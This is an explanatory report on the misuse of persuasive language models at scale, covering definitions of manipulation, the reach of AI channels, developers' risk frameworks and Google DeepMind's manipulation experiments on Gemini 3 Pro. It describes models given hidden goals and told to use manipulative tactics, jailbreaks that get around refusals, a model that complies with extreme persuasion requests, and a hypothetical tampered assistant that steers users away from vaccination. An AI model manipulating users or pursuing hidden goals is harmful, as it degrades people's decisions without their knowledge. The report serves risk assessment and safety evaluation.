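# How persuasive language models could be misused at scale, and which threats deserve priority

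## What persuasion, manipulation and misuse at scale mean

A large language model is a program that learns, from hundreds of billions of words or more, to predict how people use language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. People often use language to change each other's minds, and a model trained on so much of it can do the same, in conversation and with many people at once. Persuasion, in the broad sense now common in research on AI, means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Most persuasion is harmless and some is welcome, such as the services people pay for to push them to exercise, lose weight or practise a skill.

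*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the research, defines misuse as a person deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as a scammer who has it write phishing emails. It distinguishes this from misalignment, where a model causes harm that no user intended, for instance because it has learned to produce plausible statements instead of true ones.

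Scale depends largely on price, because a human persuader holds one conversation at a time and must be paid. Jones and Bergen treat the speed and low cost of machine-written text as a separate worry from its quality, since a model that argues no better than a person could still matter if it lets a small group talk to a million people. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Over a long series of conversations, it can also influence a person in steps too small to notice. Hardly anyone reviews these conversations, because there are too many of them.

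### Four kinds of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify influence by how much freedom it leaves the person. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", above all threats. Persuasion is influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. It is rational persuasion when it appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts in a way that weakens the person's control over their decision. Deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief.

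Under their full definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. These conditions concern the text and its probable effects, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a model has intentions. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), includes intent in its definitions. It defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing a false belief.

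The word "deliberately" is awkward to apply to software. Jones and Bergen avoid it by counting any inducement of false beliefs as deception and using a separate term, strategic deception, for systems whose falsehoods depend on rewards or instructions. In cases of misuse, the person who set the model up supplies the intention, which mostly removes the difficulty. The stricter definition, which requires intention, is therefore more convenient here. It excludes facts that a model invents without anyone wanting it to, even though these may do damage.

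For example, a woman asks an assistant (a general chatbot that people consult for information or advice) where to put £10,000. Someone who earns commission on a particular five-year savings bond has set the assistant up to recommend it.

The reply uses rational persuasion if it discloses the commission and gives the bond's interest rate, the penalty for early withdrawal and the terms of two rival accounts. She can then check each point, and the recommendation succeeds only if it holds up.

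Now suppose she mentioned earlier that her father died in debt. Every reply comes back to her father and to what her own children would go through, until signing becomes the quickest way to stop feeling frightened. This is manipulation, even though nothing in the conversation is false. Akbulut and colleagues search a model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and appeals to guilt.

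If the reply tells her that a state scheme guarantees the deposit, and no such scheme covers it, the commission-earner is deceiving her. If the assistant can open her mailbox, and a message warns that her overdraft letters will go to her employer unless she signs, the influence has become coercion. She knows she is being threatened. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish coercion from manipulation on this basis, because threats are overt while manipulation relies on covert tactics. Not every philosopher accepts that manipulation has to be covert, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite Michael Klenk's counterexamples. In 2024 they regarded coercion by AI as largely hypothetical, but it is somewhat easier to imagine when an assistant can open someone's mailbox.

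Real conversations can mix persuasion and manipulation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites good medical evidence while also shaming a client about their body. The hardest case to classify is the selective use of facts. A reply might state the bond's true rate but omit a rival account that pays more, so the woman is misled even though every sentence is accurate. Jones and Bergen use this kind of selection to show that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. This grey area matters a good deal for misuse, because an attacker has little reason to lie when selected facts would achieve the same aim. Much of the experimental evidence also falls in this area. For example, in one task set by Akbulut and colleagues, people divided money between a steady fund and a risky one after talking to a model instructed to favour one of them.

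### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage done to a person's reasoning when someone bypasses or overrides it. Outcome harm is the damage that results from what the person then believes or does, such as lost savings or an assault they would not otherwise have committed.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur alone. Even if the bond suits the woman very well, the person who frightened her into buying it has still wronged her. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, one that counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it. An honest recommendation can also end badly. She might tie her money up for five years on good advice, then lose her job in the third month and have nothing to live on. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore hold that manipulation always involves process harm and rational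 persuasion never does, though both can lead to outcome harm.

Legislators tend to focus on the outcomes of manipulation, while developers tend to focus on the process. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues note, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. A developer checking a model before release can observe how the model behaves but not what outcomes it will have, and no ethics board would approve seriously harming volunteers to find out. Outcomes also vary by person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. These are good reasons to measure process harm but weaker reasons to rank threats by it, since a million sales pitches that used guilt to sell a decent savings bond would add up to a great deal of process harm without causing a disaster.

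A focus on process can also miss an attacker who argues honestly for a harmful end. For example, a government office could post accurate, well-sourced arguments under the names of invented citizens in another country. The arguments would pass as rational persuasion, even though the people supposedly making them do not exist. El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresentation of identity as a mechanism of deception, but someone who reads only the text would not detect it.

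### Actors, channels and the number of people within reach

A pathway is one route from a deployed model to harm, made up of an actor, the actor's access to a model, a channel, a target and a result. For example, a criminal group (the actor) might download a model that its developer has published for anyone to run (access), use it to write private messages (channel) to retired people (target) and take their savings (result). If the actor is instead the company that operates the assistant, the channel changes too, because customers come to the company with questions. The victims and losses might be the same, but a bank or messaging service could interrupt the criminals and could do very little about the company. A threat model is a pathway worked out in enough detail to show what to test and what to guard against.

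Assistants are the channel with the best-documented growth. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced later in the year that it had passed one billion active users. By the start of December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year and passed one billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

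Many more people read a model's answers without having decided to use one. Google's AI Overviews, the short machine-written summaries on its search pages, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in about May 2026. AI Mode, its conversational form of search, had over one billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. People also use chatbots to search. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, says its search-like queries amount to roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*), but OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

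On social media and in private messages, the model operates through an account, and the person at the other end may take it for a human being. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Such an account could operate among these users, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them ever talk to one.

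Companion apps, such as Replika, offer a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or character over many conversations. They matter for persuasion more because of the depth of their contact with each user than because of how many users they have. El-Sayed and colleagues count trust and rapport among the main mechanisms of AI persuasion, and say the features that build them include simulated empathy, expressions of dependence on the user and romantic innuendo.

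Personal agents, assistants that act on a user's accounts as well as answering questions, are the newest channel. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, by 21 October, according to Veiga. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's equivalents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and that on 2 December they moved from a $100 monthly plan to a $20 one. Dots come only with paid plans, so ChatGPT's 100 million or so paying users are a rough upper limit on how many people could have one.

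A Dot can act without being asked. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, gives the example of a Dot noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. An agent of this kind reduces the number of steps between persuading someone and getting the result. The woman with £10,000 would only have to approve the bond's application form instead of filling it in herself.

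These totals shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods (days, weeks and months) and count some of the same people. It would be a worse mistake to treat them as the number of people an attacker can reach. A fraudster with a ChatGPT account can use it to write messages, but not to contact other ChatGPT users. Only OpenAI, or someone who has tampered with the model's output, can reach those users through ChatGPT.

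### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided opinion change into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which for Zaller means both encountering it and taking it in, and must then accept it. The chance that a message changes someone is the product of the two:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

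In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they also know enough to reject the ones that clash with their existing views. People who pay no attention might accept much of what reaches them, but almost nothing does. The people easiest to persuade are therefore often those who pay a moderate amount of attention.

Research on AI persuasion makes roughly the same division, using the terms exposure and efficacy. Exposure is whether a person receives the persuasive message, and efficacy is how much their beliefs or actions change after exposure, compared with a group that did not get the message. When researchers pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot, exposure is guaranteed, so the experiment measures only efficacy.

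A hypothetical example shows why that matters. In a country of 10 million adults, a network of fake accounts draws 2% of them into real conversations and raises support for a policy among those 200,000 people by five percentage points. The policy gains 10,000 supporters, which raises national support by 0.1 percentage points. A slanted assistant that answers questions about the same policy for 60% of adults, and raises support among them by only half a percentage point, adds 30,000 supporters.

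A five-point effect can mean different things depending on what a study measures. If 40% of a comparison group would buy the bond and 45% of those who talked to the assistant would, the effect is five percentage points, or a net five more buyers in every hundred people. Many studies instead ask people to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. A five-point rise on that scale could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that one person in ten shifted by fifty points, and it doesn't measure how many people would now vote or spend differently.

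Akbulut and colleagues use a different measure, the odds ratio. If the share of people who act rises from 40% to 45%, the odds ratio is about 1.23. If only 2% would have acted anyway, the same ratio adds less than half a percentage point. Their comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the ratios measure the effect of talking to a model compared with reading the cards. The effect compared with no message at all could be larger.

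### Rival candidates for first place

Some people would put covert political influence first, where states or campaigns use models to run fake personas that argue with real citizens. Others would start with fraud and the recruitment of individuals, because an attacker profits if even a few people hand over money, secrets or their labour. A third group would start with companion apps and commercial assistants, because they think the most likely manipulator is the company that runs the chatbot and wants to keep its subscribers or please its advertisers. The remaining candidate is the hidden steering of a widely used assistant, by its developer or by someone who has tampered with the model, which would reach people who already ask the assistant for advice.

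Jones and Bergen allow that models may add almost nothing if they can't improve on the best messages that human professionals already write, or if the output of opposing sides cancels out. On the strongest version of this view, persuasion doesn't belong on a list of catastrophic risks.

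## How a risk assessment of a persuasive model is constructed

A risk assessment is a developer's written case that a model is safe enough to release. For persuasion, it has to connect what a developer can measure, such as how many volunteers change their minds after talking to the model, with the harm that might follow when millions of people use it. The developer usually starts by identifying actors and harms, writing scenarios, and working out the minimum capability each scenario requires. It then tests the model for that capability and compares the result with what the actor could do without AI. Finally, it adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

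The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) groups these steps into five: risk identification, inherent risk assessment (the risk before safeguards), risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance. It is a useful example because it includes a threshold for manipulation and the company has published the results of testing a model against that threshold.

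Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan announced a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities allow it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during conversations with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company labels the level exploratory. The definition doesn't specify which contexts count as high-stakes, how large a change is substantial or how much harm is severe, and answering those questions is most of the work of an assessment.

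### Which laws and frameworks cover manipulation

Much of the legal pressure to assess manipulation comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks that could spread widely and damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

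xAI, the developer of the Grok models, follows the chapter closely, so xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) shows what compliance involves. The company undertakes to write a scenario for each systemic risk, setting out its causes and potential harms. It then gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. The Code allows the estimate to be a number or a label such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without ever putting a figure on manipulation.

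Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. They took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Article 5 of the Act, by contrast, applies to anyone who supplies or operates an AI system. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Harm to one person can be enough, so the person who set up an assistant to frighten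 a woman into buying a savings bond could break Article 5 even if the model's developer had assessed every systemic risk properly. The prohibition is less likely to deter a criminal group, whose members are already breaking the law against fraud.

Outside Europe's rules, developers' frameworks vary a good deal in how they cover persuasion and manipulation. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among five capabilities that the company tracks and rates as low, medium, high or critical. xAI names manipulation as one of four main risk areas, but it is the only one without a subsection explaining how the company handles it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management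 Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five areas of risk, including persuasion and manipulation.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for manipulation. Anthropic acknowledged that very persuasive models might be dangerous but judged the capability too poorly understood to include. The company has since committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Manipulation can meet those thresholds only if someone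 first shows how persuasion would lead to a catastrophe.

### How much harm counts as severe

Google DeepMind does not quantify "severe". In version 3.1 it added a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these thresholds for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people therefore crosses no threshold.

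The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists features that the risks in these frameworks share: large-scale harm, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. Manipulation fits the first two more easily than the last, since most accounts of mass manipulation involve many people changing their minds over months.

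California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework, which the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model's escape from its developer's control, or certain conduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. That conduct includes cyber attacks, extortion and theft by false pretences.

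The definition fits manipulation poorly. If a gang directed a model to defraud pensioners of $2 billion, the fraud would fall outside the definition because people were supervising the model. The same fraud run by a model without meaningful oversight might fall within it, but only if a court treated a million separate thefts as a single incident. The definition is modelled on explosions and power cuts, while harm from persuasion tends to come in small amounts spread over many victims.

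Europe's rules avoid the single-incident problem but don't specify how many deaths or how much financial loss would count as systemic risk or as "significant harm" under Article 5. A developer who wants to derive a capability threshold still has to choose a figure.

### From a scenario to a minimum capability

Developers can only assess the threats they have thought of. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests finding threats by asking experts in different fields, studying past misuse of similar technology, reviewing existing lists of risks and noting what worries policymakers. The framework itself, described below, starts with a system and a specific malicious use of it.

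For manipulation, Google DeepMind started from the distinction between process harm and outcome harm, and considered only outcome harm. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it then concentrated on the high-risk domains that its internal experts judged "least remote". Its work on cyber attacks was much more concrete. Staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous fifteen years, divided each one into phases, and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The report describes no comparable cost estimates for manipulation. These would be difficult to produce because people who have changed their minds may not know why, and manipulation doesn't leave the logs and repair bills that a cyber attack does.

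As an invented example, suppose a hostile government wants an epidemic in a rival country to do more damage. It sets up accounts that pose as local residents and uses a model to chat privately with people over 70 who are due a vaccine, aiming to persuade them to refuse it. This scenario gives the assessor an actor, a channel, a target and a result.

Suppose that each extra refusal adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and that the developer borrows from California's law and treats 50 extra deaths as severe. The government would then need 50,000 extra refusals. The smallest effect that would achieve this is

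minimum effect = 50,000 ÷ number of people reached

If the accounts hold conversations with 500,000 people, the model must raise the share who refuse by ten percentage points. With two million people, 2.5 points would be enough. With 100,000, the increase would have to be 50 points, which would require an extraordinarily persuasive model.

The model is identical in all three calculations. Google DeepMind defines its levels as capabilities that a model must have, but for persuasion the capability that matters depends on how many people the actor can reach. No test of the model can measure that, so the assessor has to estimate it from the size of past influence operations, or guess. The assessor also has to estimate or guess the 1 in 1,000, which nobody would know early in an epidemic.

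### Testing the model against a world without AI

Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, divide the evidence about a malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu). Plausibility is whether a system can perform the task even once. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether people are using it that way.

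In the vaccine case, a tester can check plausibility in an afternoon by asking the model to discourage an imaginary patient from getting vaccinated and seeing whether it produces a convincing conversation. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might bring out an ability that the tester missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and suggest a safety margin, so that a system that comes close to showing the ability is treated as having it.

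Performance is harder to establish, because the developer cannot try to persuade real pensioners to refuse a vaccine. Researchers can sometimes test a harmless equivalent. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 7,132 American state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often, which suggests that a bad actor could fake public opinion this way. To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 volunteers and measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

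Suppose the developer in the vaccine case runs a study of this kind, using an invented medical product, and finds that the model raises refusals by six percentage points. The developer then has to decide how much of that effect would remain outside the study, where people are busier, have doctors and can close the app. The developer assumes half, or three points, but has no more data to support that assumption than to support a tenth of the effect or all of it.

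The assessment next considers what the same actor could do without AI. Before 2022 the hostile government would have hired people to run its accounts, and they might have reached 100,000 pensioners with the same three-point effect, causing three deaths. Only harm beyond those three deaths counts as uplift. Google DeepMind approximates the world without AI more cheaply, using a comparison group that reads information cards. The cards are easy to standardise but cannot reply, so this comparison may underestimate what a hired human could do.

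Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level or come near the alert threshold, which the company sets slightly below that level. The report's text does not give the effect size that would cross this threshold, so outsiders can check the experiment but not the conclusion. Comparing each model with its predecessor is also a weak guide to danger, because several small increases, none of them statistically significant, can add up to a large one, so the comparison with the cards is more useful.

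Some other developers use tests that less closely resemble the harm they describe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) raises the concern that someone could use a model with a superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs for mass disinformation. xAI tested for this with a game in which Grok tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. Grok won 8% of the time, down from 13% for an earlier version, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The assessment does not connect success at this game with the ability to change a person's mind about, for example, a vaccine.

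Microsoft first screens a model for general abilities, including mathematical reasoning and software engineering, and assesses it more deeply only if it does well. This saves effort, and very capable models are probably more persuasive on the whole. But the screen could miss a model that is mediocre at mathematics and was trained specifically to persuade. Microsoft intends to replace the screen with more direct tests of each dangerous capability as those tests improve.

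### Safeguards and the risk that remains

If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google DeepMind applies two kinds of protection. Security measures stop people stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Deployment measures stop customers misusing the model. These measures include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts, fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and verifying who users are.

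For security, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, which is the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND with added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Measures may include background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock. The company does not recommend a higher level because, in its view, the "lower velocity" of the harm and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse count against security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

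These reasons are fairly good for a campaign that tries to shift opinion over several years, since journalists, platforms and opponents would have time to notice and respond. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, models instructed to promote conspiracy theories substantially raised belief in them, and later corrections reversed the effect. But someone has to know what to correct, and the correction has to reach the people who need it. The vaccine conversations are private, so a public health agency might see refusals rising without learning what the accounts had said, and the epidemic could peak within weeks.

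Deployment measures can also work if the developer is willing to use them. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But someone who runs a downloaded model privately can leave out the instruction and train the model not to refuse. Requiring accuracy also does little to stop a persuader from misleading people with selected true facts, such as a list of real but very rare side effects.

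How much a developer invests in refusals depends partly on what its framework requires. FAR.AI, a research organisation, asked recent models to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Its report, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Outside testers working for Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. The two groups may have used different requests and standards of harm.

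FAR.AI's result is compatible with Google DeepMind's decision that Gemini 3 Pro was below the manipulation level, which meant the framework did not require that level's safeguards. The company bases that decision mainly on how far people change their minds, and a model can be willing to argue for anything without being unusually persuasive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a later model, has sections on how robust the model's misuse safeguards are for cyber attacks and for weapons, but none on manipulation.

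In the vaccine case, suppose the developer expects its monitoring to stop three-quarters of the conversations. All the estimates can now go in a table, with one column for each guess about reach.

| | 500,000 people reached | 2 million people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals, at three percentage points | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Extra deaths, at 1 per 1,000 refusals | 15 | 60 |
| Deaths the actor could cause without AI | 3 | 3 |
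| Deaths that the model adds, before safeguards | 12 | 57 |
| Deaths that the model adds, after safeguards | about 1 | 12 |

On the lower guess, the model never reaches the 50-death threshold and needs no special safeguards. On the higher guess, it reaches the threshold, and the safeguards bring it back below. The experiment supplied one number, the six points, and a different result would have changed the table. But the choice of column matters more than any plausible error in the experiment, and the choice to halve the six points might too. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and a calculation like this one is more subjective than that phrase suggests.

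For a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company adds a safety case to the estimate. This is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must accept it before any general release. The GovAI commentary objects that the framework does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and that it leaves the role of outside experts vague. These gaps matter more for manipulation than for risks with better data, because an estimate based on less data depends more on who makes it.

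### Release when rivals offer the same capability

To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. The company reasons that if rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", and it may lower its recommended security for the same reason. Microsoft also considers what a model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download.

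Google DeepMind decides whether a model has reached the manipulation level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When the company then decides whether to release the model, it can switch to a baseline that already includes its competitors' models.

Suppose that six developers have models that would serve the hostile government equally well, that none has effective safeguards, and that the higher guess about reach is right. Each developer works out what its own model adds:

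harm with all six models − harm with the other five = 57 − 57 = 0

Each of the six developers calculates that its model added zero deaths, because the government would have used another model instead. Each calculation is correct, and the six sum to zero, but 57 people died who would have lived if none of the models had existed.

The rule can reasonably be defended because it accurately describes the effect of a single decision. In this example, a developer that withheld its model would save nobody and would deprive honest users of something useful. Google DeepMind also treats the comparison as one of several considerations, and the first developer to release such a model could not use it. But that last limit is weaker than it seems, because the first developer might have guessed that the accounts would reach only 500,000 people, concluded that its model was below the threshold and released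 it without safeguards. It might also have had no framework at all. Every later developer can then point to a model already on the market, so the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for the rest.

The same problem arises in reverse when a developer fixes its safeguards. If one of the six developers stops every misuse of its model, the government switches to another developer's model and the deaths continue. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

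The rule also applies to some pathways much better than others. An actor that brings its own audience, as the hostile government does with its accounts, can replace one persuasive model with another. Substitution doesn't work when the audience belongs to the product. If someone tampered with Gemini so that it quietly discouraged its users from vaccination, the existence of an equally persuasive rival would not reduce the danger, because Gemini's users would not be talking to the rival. An assessor would have to capture this danger under the size of the release, where a billion monthly users should count heavily against the developer.

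No developer's framework makes anyone responsible for the total harm. The European Commission's AI Office is the most obvious candidate, because the Code requires signatories to send it a report on each model that poses systemic risk, which lets it compare several developers' assumptions. But under the Code, developers make commitments only about their own models, and none of these covers the combined effect. Each developer could make a modest improvement by publishing both the harm relative to a world without generative AI and the harm relative to the current market. In the example, these figures would be 57 and zero, and a regulator who saw six such pairs would at least know that the zeros left out some of the harm.

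Even then, the figure of 57 would be a forecast. Checking it would require the kind of evidence that Goldstein and Sastry call observed use, and a developer can watch for misuse only on its own servers. If the government had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, no developer would have a record of the conversations. The deaths would appear in hospital statistics, but these do not record who persuaded a patient to refuse a vaccine.

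## How models are tested for persuasion and manipulation

Evidence of actual misuse is scarce, so most of what developers know about a model's persuasiveness comes from tests. Experiments with people estimate how well a model persuades, which is where the six percentage points in the vaccine example came from. Conversations between two models cost far less, and researchers use them to compare many models at once. Tests of willingness measure whether a model will argue for something harmful when a customer asks it to, which matters for judging safeguards. All of these results tend to be reported simply as persuasion, even though a model can score high on one test and low on another.

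### Rating a text and changing a mind

An early OpenAI test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. According to *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), one group wrote arguments and another judged how persuasive they were. The judges were not the people whose opinions were being challenged, so a model could score well without changing anyone's mind.

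A judge in this position is guessing how an argument would affect a stranger, and can easily score a reply highly because it is long or polished. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, note that length partly predicts the human ratings used to train one automated scorer. Judges also can't feel the effect of a reply on the person it was written for. The woman with £10,000 might sign because the assistant keeps mentioning her father's debts, but a judge who has never met her would probably find the same reply clumsy.

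Replacing the human raters with a model makes the test cheaper but doesn't fix this problem. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, automated methods agree strongly with people when scoring arguments, but agreement is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. So automated methods can predict fairly well which text people will call persuasive, but this doesn't show whether the text persuades them. To find that out, researchers have to ask people what they think before and after the conversation, and preferably give them a chance to act on their views.

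### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from online work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They ran nine experiments, three in each country, on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which also argued for one side. In half of the conversations, the researchers told Gemini to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it the hidden goal without the tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

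Participants then gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a further $1 on their choice and whether to see an adviser. In the health task, they compared two food supplements, and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply or ask to see an adviser. British and Indian participants saw equivalent sums in their own currencies. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

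Participants who started on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as switching if their score crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or in agreement counted as hardening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

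| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: hardened their view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: hardened their view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
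| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: hardened their view | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini affected people's opinions much more than their financial decisions. In the finance task, the share who switched funds was 30 points higher when Gemini had instructions to manipulate than with the cards, but the share who staked their bonus was only ten points higher. In the policy task, the difference was 18 points for switching but less than three points for donations, and the difference in donations could be due to chance. An assessor who used the opinion figures to estimate effects on behaviour would overestimate the harm several times over.

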